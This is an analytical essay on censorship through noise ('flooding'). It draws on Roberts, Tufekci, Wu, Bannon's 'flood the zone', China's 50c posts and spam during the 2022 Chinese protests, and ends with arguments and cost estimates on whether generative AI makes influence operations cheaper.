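# Flooding the zone: censorship through noise and cheap AI-generated content

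## What flooding means and where the phrases come from

Flooding is the practice of putting out so much material that people are less likely to notice, find or believe other information, without removing anything or punishing anyone. For example, a government that wants its citizens to ignore a protest can delete the reports and jail the people who wrote them, or it can leave the reports up and post a great deal about something else. Many writers call the second approach "censorship through noise" because people may end up knowing just as little. The practice is older than generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request), but these systems have revived interest in it by making material cheap to produce.

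The claim that somebody produced a flood is easy to confuse with the claims that it reached anyone and that it displaced true information people would otherwise have taken in. Evidence of production is usually the easiest to collect, but it doesn't establish the other two claims. An agency can pay for a million comments that nobody reads, and people who do read them can still hear from a neighbour about the protest the comments were meant to hide.

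### When there was one announcer to threaten

Older censorship depended on having few channels to control. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studies protest movements, illustrated this with a story from Turkey in a January 2018 *Wired* essay. Officers who had seized power there in 1960 let national radio broadcast a football match live, but they kept guns trained on the announcer in case he made a political remark that might stir up resistance. The method worked because everyone who followed the match by radio heard it through him.

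A year earlier, in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci had described a case from the same country in which the bottleneck was gone. In December 2011 Turkish jets killed thirty-four Kurdish smugglers from around the village of Roboski. Television managers held back the news while they waited for instructions from the government. Serdar Akinan, a journalist in one of those newsrooms, bought his own plane ticket, photographed a line of coffins with his phone and posted the picture on Instagram and Twitter. Shortly afterwards the stations had to report the deaths.

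Tufekci concluded in the *Wired* essay that the most effective censorship now works on people's trust and attention and lets the speech itself go ahead. This draws on her book, where she defines censorship as "denial of attention" by many means, including blocking. She also gives a practical reason why governments would turn to the other means. China began building its system for blocking foreign websites decades ago, and it has a domestic software industry to supply substitutes for Facebook and Twitter. A government that starts late, such as Russia's, would find this very expensive to copy. She says such governments instead rely on a glut of information and on harassing their critics.

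### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2014), in her doctoral dissertation *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, had by then listed flooding alongside older methods of censorship. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) defined fear as censorship that threatens punishment, so that people censor themselves. In China it falls mostly on journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information take more time or money to reach without forbidding it. Her standard example is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, though anyone willing to spend some time and money can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN). Flooding is "censorship through distraction or dilution of information". Her examples are government workers who post comments under assumed identities, and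 newspapers that are instructed to publish coordinated articles at sensitive moments.

Roberts's central idea is that friction and flooding both act as a tax on information. Friction makes information more expensive or slower to get. Flooding makes people work to tell good information from bad, when it is easier to take whatever they find first. Anyone who wants the information enough can still get it, but the tax works because most people don't want it very much. In an interview with Sarah Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts said that people are busy and usually not that interested in politics, so a small tax can have a big effect on what they learn.

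Even a small inconvenience can put people off. Surveys that Roberts cites found that only about 3–5% of urban residents in China used a VPN. People who knew they could get round the Firewall but didn't do so mostly said that they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few mentioned fear. These figures measure friction. It is reasonable to infer that the effort of sorting through a flood puts people off in the same way, but the surveys didn't test this.

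The division also helps explain why a government with full power to punish might prefer to flood, since flooding avoids two problems with fear. The first is that fear only works if people know what they must not say, and telling them draws their attention to it. Roberts told Henry Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that visible censorship signals that the government has something to hide, and so can send people towards the banned material. (This is usually called the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawyer tried to suppress photographs of her house and made them famous.) The second is that when fear works too well, citizens stop complaining and the government no longer learns of their grievances.

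This kind of censorship is weaker in a crisis, when people are more willing to go to the trouble of getting around it. VPN use in China jumped in the days after the Tianjin explosion of 2015, when many people badly wanted to know what had happened. Roberts told Chen that her book measures how censorship affects access to information, and that she could say little about its effect on what people think or do.

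### Scarce attention and American law

A tax of this kind has much effect only when attention is scarce. In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, an essay first published in 2017, the Columbia law professor Tim Wu argues that speech used to be scarce, but now listeners' attention is. He takes this idea from Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". On this view, the bottleneck has moved from the speaker to the listener, and anyone who wants to control speech can target listeners' attention.

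American free speech law developed to protect speakers from government punishment. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, but in Wu's telling it lay dormant until judges reacted to the prosecution of people who spoke against the First World War. Judges eventually began to protect these dissidents. During the same war, the government also ran a propaganda agency, the Committee on Public Information, with more than 150,000 employees. Nobody seriously challenged the propaganda in court, although Wu thinks it probably influenced what Americans said and read more than the prosecutions did.

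The resulting law protects speakers from punishment by the state, but flooding doesn't involve such punishment. The First Amendment binds only the American state, so it doesn't apply if private people or a foreign government produce the flood. If the American government produces it, courts are likely to treat it as the government's own speech, which the Amendment doesn't restrict either. Wu gives an example from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to revoke the net neutrality rules. Somebody used bots and stolen identities to file comments against the rules in the names of more than a hundred thousand people. The First Amendment didn't help people whose genuine comments were lost among the fake ones. It might even hinder attempts to prevent flooding, since a law to keep foreign money out of election material on the big platforms would itself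 face a free speech challenge.

In a revised version for the *Michigan Law Review*, Wu (2018) put more weight on prosecutors and regulators, who can pursue fraud and the impersonation of real people without a new constitutional theory. A reply to the original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that the threats are serious but objects to the word "obsolete". Its author argues that the issues Wu raises matter so much only because of what the First Amendment, as the Supreme Court applies it, has already done.

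Another objection concerns Wu's evidence that flooding can be as effective as traditional censorship. He mostly cites counts of output, such as hundreds of millions of Chinese posts and tens of millions of automated accounts. These counts help show that somebody produced a flood, but it follows that the flood kept listeners from hearing something only if attention is as scarce and as easy to capture as Wu assumes.

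### Flooding the zone

"Flood the zone", the best-known phrase for censorship through noise, comes from American football, where an attacking team floods a zone by sending more receivers into it than the defenders can cover. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, gave the phrase its political sense over lunch with the writer Michael Lewis, who reported the remark for Bloomberg in February 2018. Bannon said that the Democrats didn't matter, that the media were the real opposition, and that "the way to deal with them is to flood the zone with shit." *Through Steve Bannon's Eyes* (Goddard, 2018) reprinted the passage.

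People who quote only the last few words of Bannon's remark tend to miss that "them" means journalists. In CNN's *This infamous Steve Bannon quote is key to understanding America's crazy politics* (2021), Brian Stelter quoted the remark in full and added the writer Jonathan Rauch's interpretation: "This is not about persuasion: This is about disorientation." Rauch may have described well what followed, but he went further than Bannon, who named an opponent and a way to deal with it but didn't mention the public's state of mind.

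Bannon was more specific in March 2019, in a PBS interview about the first weeks of Trump's presidency. He said the media can only focus on one thing at a time. "Every day we hit them with three things. They'll bite on one," and the administration would get the rest done. Ben Smith (2025), in *'Almost like surrender'*, an article for the news site Semafor, calls this a cleaned-up version of the 2018 line, but the material is also different. Bannon himself described the 2018 material as rubbish, whereas the three things were executive orders or other acts of government. Three a day is also a small number, which would overwhelm a newsroom only if it could follow just one.

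Smith visited Bannon in February 2025, in the opening weeks of Trump's second term, and asked whether this was what he had had in mind. Bannon answered, "Of course. It's worked." As evidence, he cited the news channel MSNBC's coverage of the administration's dismissal of officials at the FBI and the Justice Department. The dismissals happened on a Friday, and he said that by Sunday the story had dropped out of the top half of the programme. He also insisted that the flood was mostly well-prepared substance, though "you have to have some bullcrap." Bannon is an interested party describing one channel over one weekend. His account is some evidence that a story can move down the running order quickly, but hardly any evidence that viewers failed to learn of the dismissals.

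Smith reports that the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein interpreted the barrage differently. Klein thought it concealed a weak president with narrow majorities, and that a slower, more patient Trump would be more worrying. Smith found Bannon's account plausible, but suggested that Trump might be losing control of his own agenda by dominating the news every day, since a hasty decision from January might come to define the year.

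### Censorship through noise

The phrase "censorship through noise" rests on a contrast between silence and noise that the Italian novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco drew around 2009. Writers often credit the phrase to Tufekci. The argument is hers as much as anyone's, but in her book she writes of denial of attention, information glut and "censorship by disinformation", and Eco's contrast was in print years before her *Wired* essay. In *Casual writings*, a post on the blog Rio Wang, Eco's Hungarian translator explains the pun behind the contrast. A *velina* was a sheet of thin typing paper. The Fascist propaganda ministry used such sheets to tell editors what they could and couldn't print, and the word came to mean censorship. Much later, young women on roller skates delivered typed news items to the comic hosts of a popular television show, and viewers called the women *veline* too. The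 word became a political joke in 2009, when Silvio Berlusconi's party nominated actresses, singers and television presenters for the European Parliament.

Eco used the joke to make a serious distinction between two kinds of censorship. The old *velina* was "censorship by silence", which tried to prevent bad behaviour by not mentioning it. The new kind was "censorship by noise", in which talking a great deal about other things keeps people from speaking of bad behaviour. An article in the Italian magazine Doppiozero calls the second kind additive censorship, because it works by adding material indiscriminately and doesn't require deleting anything or lying.

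The phrase "censorship through noise" was in use in English by 2019, when the Soviet-born British journalist Peter Pomerantsev published *This Is Not Propaganda*. In his review of the book, *Dark Days Are Coming*, Douglas Smith (2019) picked out the phrase along with "white jamming", a term he associates with the Russian media analyst Vasily Gatov. White jamming means surrounding people with so much conflicting information that they feel helpless. McKay Coppins brought "censorship through noise" to a much larger readership in *The Atlantic* in 2020. He wrote that leaders no longer need to silence a dissident in the street when they can drown him out with a megaphone, and that scholars call this censorship through noise (quoted in Neil Godfrey, *The New Propaganda*, 2020).

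The meaning had shifted between Eco and Gatov. Eco's noise was light entertainment that left no viewer unsure what was true, whereas Gatov's jamming is meant to create that uncertainty.

### Three effects

These authors have different effects in mind, and the effects need different things to work.

Distraction moves attention to another subject, as Eco's television shows and Bannon's three executive orders do. The material must be interesting or important enough to draw people away, but there needn't be much of it.

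Dilution makes a given item a smaller share of what people come across. It works through quantity, so the added material can be dull. Someone looking for one honest comment among a hundred thousand copies faces dilution even if none of the copies holds his attention.

To make people doubt which of many claims to trust, the material has to be about the same subject as the information it competes with. Tufekci describes how messages overran Swedish online forums when the country was debating its relations with NATO. Many were worried questions, such as whether the alliance would store secret nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. The claims were false, but they spread into the traditional news media, and the defence minister ended up answering them as he toured the country. American and European analysts suspected Russia, but nobody could prove it was responsible. People left in doubt may well see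 the true account and not believe it, so a count of what they saw would miss the damage.

Tufekci also argues that doubt favours whoever already holds power. People who want change have to convince others of something, while those who want things to stay the same may only need others to give up on finding out what is true. I think this claim about motive holds up only if confused people do withdraw from politics.

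 It also depends on the confusion not turning people against the government itself, which her argument leaves open.

### What flooding is not

Unlike a single lie, a flood can succeed even if people believe none of it, as long as it draws their attention elsewhere, keeps them from seeing a report they would have read, or makes them stop trusting reports in general. The material therefore need not be false. It can consist of real executive orders or entirely accurate praise for a country's history.

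Harassment also uses volume, and often the same hired commenters, but it burdens the speaker. The columnist Lindy West, whom Wu quotes, said that abuse "floods" her Twitter feed every time she publishes something controversial. West could still get heard, but the abuse made speaking unbearable, and she eventually left the platform. Flooding in the sense used here burdens the audience. The blog The Laboratorium (2017) describes Tufekci's view as a listener-focused theory of censorship, and it lists burying speech under competing messages separately from sowing doubt about that speech.

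Unplanned clutter is harder to distinguish from flooding. According to the same blog, some people would say that being buried in distracting messages is normal in modern life. Advertisements, celebrity gossip and a busy news day all draw attention away from a report as effectively as a propaganda office could. Flooding differs in purpose, because it is an attempt to make other information count for less. But outsiders can rarely observe that purpose directly, and a reader who misses the report is no better off if nobody intended it.

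### Dilution in numbers

An invented example shows how much effect dilution alone can have. Suppose 1,000 items are in circulation, 50 of them report a certain event, and a reader looks at 20 items at random. Each has a 95% chance of being about something else, so the chance that none of the 20 reports the event is roughly 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The reader therefore has a 64% chance of seeing at least one report.

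Now suppose somebody adds 9,000 filler items. All 50 reports are still there, but they make up 0.5% of the total, down from 5%. The chance that all 20 items miss the event rises to 0.995 to the power of 20, about 90%, so the chance of seeing a report falls to about 10%. To get the same result by deletion, a censor would have had to remove 45 of the 50 reports. The reader would now have to look at about 200 items to get back to the old odds, and this tenfold increase in reading is a measure of Roberts's tax. The early filler has the largest effect. The first 1,000 items cut the chance of seeing a report from 64% to 40%, while the last 1,000 cut it by only about one percentage point.

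The example assumes that nothing ranks the items, and that the reader never searches for the event by name or hears about it from anyone else. Real platforms and search engines rank items automatically. If the ranking puts the filler at the bottom, the 9,000 items may change almost nothing, but if it favours the filler, the reader's chance of learning about the event could fall below 10%. Even with a 10% chance, in a city of a million such readers, nearly a hundred thousand would know what happened and could tell the others.

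## How distraction works in China and in the American press

In the invented example, burying a report took nine filler items for every item already in circulation. The best-documented real flood has a far lower ratio. It consists of 50c posts, social media comments that people write at the direction of the Chinese government and pass off as the views of ordinary citizens. (The name comes from a rumour that the writers earn 50 Chinese cents a post.) *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017), the first large study of these posts, estimated that officials write about 448 million of them a year and found that hardly any argue with anyone.

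### The Zhanggong emails

Until December 2014, writers on the subject relied mostly on anecdotes and leaked instructions, because nobody outside the government could tell which posts were 50c posts. That month, an anonymous blogger released two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province, in south-eastern China. People who wrote 50c posts had been sending the office copies to claim credit for them. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the emails.

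Government offices wrote 99.3% of these posts. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth, and more than 200 offices contributed, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. The researchers found no sign that anyone received 50 cents, or any extra pay, and they guess it was part of the job. Roberts told Farrell that governments flood social media with armies of people or bots, but the evidence from Zhanggong strongly suggested that people wrote every post. AI could now largely remove the need for that labour.

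Most journalists and scholars had believed that 50c writers pick fights with the government's critics, and so had Chinese internet users. King and colleagues looked at 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of being 50c writers, and 65% of these either taunted foreign countries or argued about something controversial. Only 5% were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans or thanks to revolutionary martyrs. In a random sample of 200 real 50c posts from a leak, the researchers found none that taunted or argued. They estimated statistically that about 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading and 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

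Officials might have sent in only the posts that made them look good. To check, the researchers downloaded all 167,977 posts they could find from 498 accounts that were named in the emails and hosted on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Among these posts, the share of cheerleading was lower, at 51%, and the share of argument was higher, at 6%. The rest were factual reports and uncontroversial praise. The 80% figure may therefore partly reflect what officials chose to report, but argument was rare in both sets of posts.

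To study posts beyond Zhanggong, King and colleagues needed a way to identify 50c accounts without leaked emails. They selected accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post by the local government. They applied this rule in 100 counties, drawn at random from the 1,338 whose county governments had a comparable public presence. Cheerleading made up 64% of the posts they found, while taunting and argument made up about 4% each.

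They then posed as ordinary users and sent account owners private messages that praised a comment and asked whether its author had any experience of "public opinion guidance management" or online commenting. Only 6.5% of the people they contacted replied. Among those who replied, 59% of the people they had predicted to be 50c writers said yes, as did 57% of the writers they already knew from the leak and 19% of a random sample of users who were very unlikely to be 50c writers. We would expect the first two rates to be this close if nearly all the predictions were right. But the researchers kept the sample size secret to protect the people involved, so readers can't calculate how many wrong predictions would still be consistent with the result.

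After an early draft of the study reached the press, the state-owned newspaper *Global Times* ran an editorial defending "public opinion guidance" as necessary. King and colleagues treat the editorial as confirmation of their findings because it didn't dispute them. They read too much into it, since a newspaper can leave a claim alone for many reasons, and the editorial did hint that they had mixed up official posts with those of unauthorised groups.

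### Holidays, meetings and riots

At least 35,000 of the 43,757 leaked posts came in eight bursts. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, praised veterans and martyrs around the Qingming festival, when Chinese families honour their dead. Another 1,100 posts followed the Shanshan riots in Xinjiang, on the other side of the country. At 5:30 that afternoon the Zhanggong office circulated an email that flagged three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8:00 it was telling the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan.

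King and colleagues infer that the government wants to draw attention away from anything with collective action potential, the likelihood that an event or discussion will bring people together in the real world, for example in a protest. The Shanshan burst and a burst of 3,500 posts after a railway explosion in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, fit this well, but together they make up only about 11% of the archive. One of the other bursts promoted the "China Dream", possibly because *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had told city governments to campaign on it. The rest fell on holidays, political meetings and the anniversary of a subsidy programme, which any propaganda office might mark anyway. The researchers reply that protests are more likely around holidays and political meetings. Qingming, a day for honouring the dead, can draw attention to the people killed at Tiananmen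 in 1989, and the central and provincial governments had both told officials to be vigilant around it. This is a reasonable answer, but posts about dead heroes at Qingming could still be either distraction or routine propaganda.

There is better evidence that orders came from the top. In February 2014 Xi told a meeting of senior leaders that officials needed a good grasp of how to guide opinion online. Zhanggong's writers opened 156 new accounts that month, compared with a monthly average of 7.7.

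### Checking the 448 million

King and colleagues reached their national total by scaling up from Zhanggong. They publish each step, so anyone can redo the sums.

| Step | Published calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in Zhanggong in a year | 30,215 leaked posts × 1,031 ÷ 202 accounts | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 residents × 62%) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × about 20.1 million internet users | 10.65 million |
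| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million internet users | 0.7255 |
| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million internet users | 448.0 million |

The first step allows for posts missing from the leak. The emails contained 202 accounts that fit the researchers' rule, and a search of Weibo found another 829 in the same district. Including these accounts multiplies the total by five, assuming all 829 belonged to 50c writers who posted as often as the others. If half of the 829 belonged to ordinary people, the national total would be 40% lower.

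The third and fourth steps use different figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi. The researchers assume that Jiangxi has the same rate as Zhanggong, 0.531 posts per internet user. They multiply that rate by 20.1 million users, then divide the result by 14.68 million. Using the same figure both times would have left the rate at 0.531. Multiplying that by China's 617.58 million internet users gives about 328 million posts, not 448 million. The higher total could still be right if only about 45% of Zhanggong's residents were online, instead of the 62% used in the second step, but King and colleagues don't argue for this. The abstract on King's web page for the article still gives 448 million.

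King and colleagues also overstate how common the posts were. They write that the government fabricates about 1 in every 178 posts on commercial social media sites, a figure that seems to come from dividing by all 448 million fabricated posts. By their own account, though, more than half of those went to government websites. That leaves 212 million among roughly 80.4 billion posts on commercial sites, or about 1 in 380. Starting from 328 million instead, with the same split between sites, gives about 1 in 520.

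So few posts would hardly dilute anything if they were spread evenly over the year. They would have to arrive together to have much effect. The Qingming burst made up about 60% of the posts leaked from its year. If every district in China had done the same and the burst had lasted a week, 50c posts would still have been only about 1 in 12 of that week's posts on commercial sites, based on the published total of 212 million. Even that estimate is probably too high, because Zhanggong lies in one of the Communist Party's earliest base areas and may commemorate its martyrs more than other places do.

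An account with ten followers reaches almost nobody directly, but King and colleagues point out that its owner can still find readers by commenting under popular posts. They didn't count how many people saw these comments.

### Why change the subject?

In their theory, the Chinese government follows two rules. The first is to stay out of controversies, so it neither deletes criticism of leaders and policies nor argues with it. The second is to try to stop any discussion that could lead to collective action, by deleting posts and distracting people.

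The first rule seems surprising for an authoritarian government. Many political scientists had assumed that such governments suppress grievances because people who know their grievances are shared can organise against the state. King and colleagues reply that people under unelected rulers already know of plenty of grievances that an aspiring revolutionary could use, so one more makes little difference. Complaints also help Beijing judge the officials who run China's 2,862 counties. The danger to the government comes from people knowing that others are gathering. Distraction suits this theory because arguing with someone tends to prolong a dispute, whereas changing the subject may end it.

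The researchers think it unlikely that the posts are meant to dilute negative opinion. A post about martyrs doesn't change the balance of praise and criticism on, say, housing policy. It does make criticism a smaller share of all posts, and they say more research is needed on whether this affects what people believe. Dilution also seems doubtful because adding one post to every 380 shrinks everything else's share by only about a quarter of one per cent.

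King and colleagues argue that big bursts of irrelevant posts must distract people to some degree, because attention is limited. But they say they couldn't measure how much, or whether the strategy works. Their study is strong evidence that officials produced a flood of posts, and weaker evidence about why. It contains no evidence that the posts caused anyone to miss news of a riot.

Roberts had come somewhat closer to measuring an effect in her dissertation. She compared the number of newspapers that ran coordinated articles on a topic with the number of Google results, both across the web and on one Chinese and one foreign site. She then estimated how many more results would appear if eleven papers took part instead of ten. This measures how far propaganda spreads, which bears on whether it reaches people, but extra copies of one article don't show that readers missed another. When Chen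 asked about effects on opinion, Roberts recommended a study of a curriculum change and a study of giving people a VPN, neither of which tested flooding.

*Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) retells a case from Margaret Roberts's book *Censored*. In August 2014 an earthquake killed and injured thousands of people in Yunnan province. Within hours the Chinese media were full of an internet celebrity's apparent confession to gambling and prostitution, and the Chinese Red Cross begged the public to ignore the scandal. The plea suggests that people at the time thought the distraction was working, though it can't show how much coverage the earthquake would otherwise have had.

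### Did Trump's tweets divert the press?

An American president can't order the media to cover a celebrity, so he has to hope that reporters will choose to cover a distraction, as Bannon said they would. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether Trump's tweets distracted the media from the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to his campaign. For each of the 731 days from his inauguration in January 2017, they counted the *New York Times* articles and ABC evening news headlines that contained "Russia" or "Mueller", and how often Trump's tweets used "China", "jobs" or "immigration", three of his favourite subjects. If the tweets worked as a distraction, Trump should have tweeted more about these subjects on days with more coverage of the investigation, and that coverage should have fallen the day after he did so.

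They found both patterns, but the first more clearly. Each additional ABC headline went with about 0.2 more uses of the three words on the same day. Each additional use of one of the words went with 0.4 fewer articles in the next day's *New York Times* and 0.04 fewer ABC headlines. If the tweets had no effect, chance would produce results at least as large as these last two about one time in twenty. When the researchers estimated both patterns together, the drop in coverage was clear in some versions of the analysis and could easily have been chance in others. They acknowledge that this result is less robust.

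Together, the estimates imply that a hundred extra *New York Times* articles would have led to 1.2 more uses of the three words, which would have led to half an article less the next day. For ABC, a hundred extra headlines would have led to less than one fewer. So even if the tweets caused the whole drop, they offset less than 1% of the coverage that prompted them. This calculation leaves out other subjects Trump may have used to divert attention. The researchers did test 1,485 pairs of words from his tweets and found many more that fitted both patterns than they would expect by chance.

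The main difficulty is that something else could have caused both the change in Trump's tweets and the change in coverage of Mueller. On the day of a good jobs report, for example, Trump had a reason to tweet about jobs, and the next day's paper had an economic story to print in place of one about Mueller. Lewandowsky and colleagues allowed for differences between weeks, long-term trends and coverage on earlier days, but accept that no study of this kind can rule out hidden causes.

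The researchers also repeated the analysis with topics that posed no threat to Trump. For five subjects such as gardening and football, almost no word pairs showed both patterns. Their comparison with Brexit is less convincing than it looks. The estimated link between Brexit coverage and Trump's tweets was more than twice as large as the one for Mueller coverage, but so imprecise that it might have been zero. The difference between the two links was not statistically significant.

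The data also cannot show that Trump meant to divert anyone. If the drop was real, it is interesting because the newspaper's editors wanted to keep covering the investigation.

### Disasters during the Olympics

A more convincing test needs a distraction that nobody timed to hide the story. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses the Olympic Games. It examines 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. American television news covered about 10% of them, and the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about 19%. The timing of earthquakes and storms doesn't depend on the Olympics, so if disasters get less coverage during the Games, other news is probably crowding them out.

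A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how busy the news was each day by how long broadcasts spent on their top three items. When those items took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. They estimated that a disaster at the busiest time for news needed about six times as many deaths as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief.

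"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" opens with two Indian storms of similar size. One struck in May 1999, on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. The American networks didn't cover the storm, and its victims got no American relief. The other struck about a year earlier, when there was less other news. It was covered, and the American ambassador declared a disaster two days later.

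This is much stronger evidence of displacement than the evidence from Zhanggong or Trump's tweets, and it traces the effect to a government decision. It also shows that true and important news can displace other stories. But an evening news programme lasted half an hour, so a long item on one story left less time for the rest. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, NBC covered nothing else. A website has no such limit on what it can publish, so one story can crowd out another there only through ranking or the limits of readers' attention.

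### Who filled Twitter with escort ads?

In November 2022 an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many blamed China's strict COVID-19 controls for hampering the victims' escape. Protests spread to several cities. People who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of those cities found page after page of escort ads. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* cites an analysis in which more than 95% of the latest results for "Beijing" at one point came from suspected spam accounts.

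Some observers accused the Chinese government of burying news of the protests. ABC 17 News reported that Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said another researcher's early findings pointed to "an intentional attack to throw up informational chaff". In a letter of 6 December, Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office asked Twitter whether it had any sign that a state was responsible. Others doubted this from the start. Semafor's *Twitter's Chinese sex bots may just be sex bots* warned against assuming that Chinese-language pornography is always connected to the government.

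Stamos's own institute, the Stanford Internet Observatory, soon published the most careful analysis, David Thiel's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* (2022). Twitter took days to remove spam, so in a search at any moment, the last few days seemed to have more spam than the days before, which moderators had already cleaned up. Thiel searched for 39 cities several times to see whether the apparent surge would move. His first search, on 29 November, showed a peak of about 70,000 tweets on the 28th. When he searched for the same week again on 8 December, nearly half of the tweets in that peak were gone. Another search showed plenty of spam from 15 November, before the fire, and a search on 4 December found even more of it after the protests had largely died down.

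Thiel concluded that the spam had drowned out news of the protests, but found no evidence that the government had designed it to do so. His argument from timing is strong, because a campaign to hide the protests would have had little reason to grow after they faded. His argument that a government would have targeted protest hashtags instead of city names is less persuasive. Someone who has heard only that something is happening in Shanghai will search for "Shanghai", so a censor might well target city names.

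The spam continued long after the protests, which also fits a commercial motive. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) counted more than a thousand spam accounts in searches in mid-May 2024. Ads for sexual services filled the results for Chinese cities, and spam also appeared in searches for places outside China.

The accusation surfaced again in early 2026, this time from Nikita Bier, head of product at X, as Twitter is now called. Replying to complaints that Chinese-language search on X was unusable, he said the Chinese government floods it with pornography whenever there is political unrest, according to The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026). He said the government had 5 to 10 million accounts for this purpose. Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out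 unrest* notes that Twitter had previously linked far smaller networks to the Chinese state, including about 174,000 accounts in 2020.

Bier can see account records that outsiders can't, so his statement deserves some weight. But he only joined the company in July 2025, and blaming Beijing excuses X for a search function that had been full of spam for years. Even if he is right about recent unrest, that wouldn't explain why the spam of 2022 began before the fire and kept growing after the protests.

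## The argument that generative AI makes flooding cheap

Chinese officials had to spend working time on every 50c post. Many researchers and journalists now argue that generative AI lifts this limit and so makes flooding more dangerous. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The labour of writing limited the size of earlier floods.
2. Generative AI removes most of the cost of that labour without making the writing worse.
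3. More content takes attention or trust away from true information.
4. Readers, platforms and institutions can't filter the extra content at a matching price.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Cheap writing adds little if copying and pasting was already enough to flood a forum, and the cost of new material hardly matters if nobody sees it.

### Early warnings

Renée DiResta (2020), then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, predicted in *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* that text generators would make the supply of propaganda "essentially infinite". The article appeared in *The Atlantic* a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that writes text. DiResta described how Russian military intelligence had invented a freelance journalist called Alice Donovan and a news outlet about Syria. The officers behind them plagiarised articles to save time,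 and the copying helped editors to unravel the operation. DiResta expected text generators to remove such clues.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) predicted that cheap text would draw more groups into influence operations (organised and usually concealed efforts to shape what a public thinks or talks about). They also expected campaigns to become larger and harder to spot, since every post could have its own wording. They could already point to some trials, including one in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered both kinds equally often on some topics, and answered GPT-3's emails only slightly less often on others.

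These were experiments by academics. CyberScoop, reporting on the predictions, wrote that nobody had yet used large language models in an influence campaign, though someone did so within the year.

### Was writing the bottleneck?

The usual evidence that floods needed a lot of labour is the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore et al., 2025) reports that it had 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, which is only about two and a half items per person. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a Russian news report that a later outfit, apparently linked to the agency, expected each employee to write 200 comments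 per shift. Either the 400 people produced far more than these 1,000 items a week, or they spent most of their time on something other than writing.

China's government wasn't obviously short of writers either. At 20 posts an hour, 448 million posts would take 22.4 million hours. That is a year's full-time work for about 11,000 people, or about four in each of China's 2,862 counties.

Some floods needed almost no writing. Musser estimates that accounts linked to Saudi Arabia posted about 17 million of the tweets that Twitter had exposed as inauthentic by the end of 2021. Musser also notes that many of the Saudi and Egyptian tweets were Quran passages that software posted automatically. The escort ads that filled searches for Chinese cities in 2022 didn't depend on new text either.

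Before generative AI, it was already easy to post large volumes of text, but harder to make the posts varied. Goldstein and colleagues explain that networks of automated accounts in 2014–2016 gave themselves away by repeatedly posting the same text. Twitter changed how it picked trending topics to reduce their influence, and some state propagandists moved to fewer, more carefully developed fake personas. The work of writing varied posts therefore limited anyone who wanted to imitate a crowd of individuals. It was much less of a limit for someone who only wanted to bury a search term and could count on the platform to leave the copies up.

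### What the writing costs

Musser built a model of the costs in 2023, when most propagandists would still have wanted a person to check what a language model wrote. It compares the cost of a post that a person writes with the cost of one that a person only approves. It has five main variables: the hourly wage (w), the number of posts a person can write in an hour (L), how many times faster a person can check a post than write one (α), the cost of running the model for one post (c), and the share of its posts that are usable (p). Using the model is cheaper whenever

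(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L

For example, in the middle of each range that Musser considers, a person earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs about 36 cents. If checking a model's draft is six times faster than writing a post, checking costs about 6 cents per draft, and running the model adds about 1 cent. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs a little over 9 cents, about three quarters less than one written by a person.

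Musser didn't know the true values of his inputs, so he drew them at random 10,000 times. On average, a human-written post cost 44 cents, and using the language model saved money once a quarter of its output was usable. With three quarters usable, it saved about two thirds of the writing cost, or $3 million over 10 million posts, though plausible savings ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The wage and output figures come from a few news reports and job adverts, nearly all about Russia.

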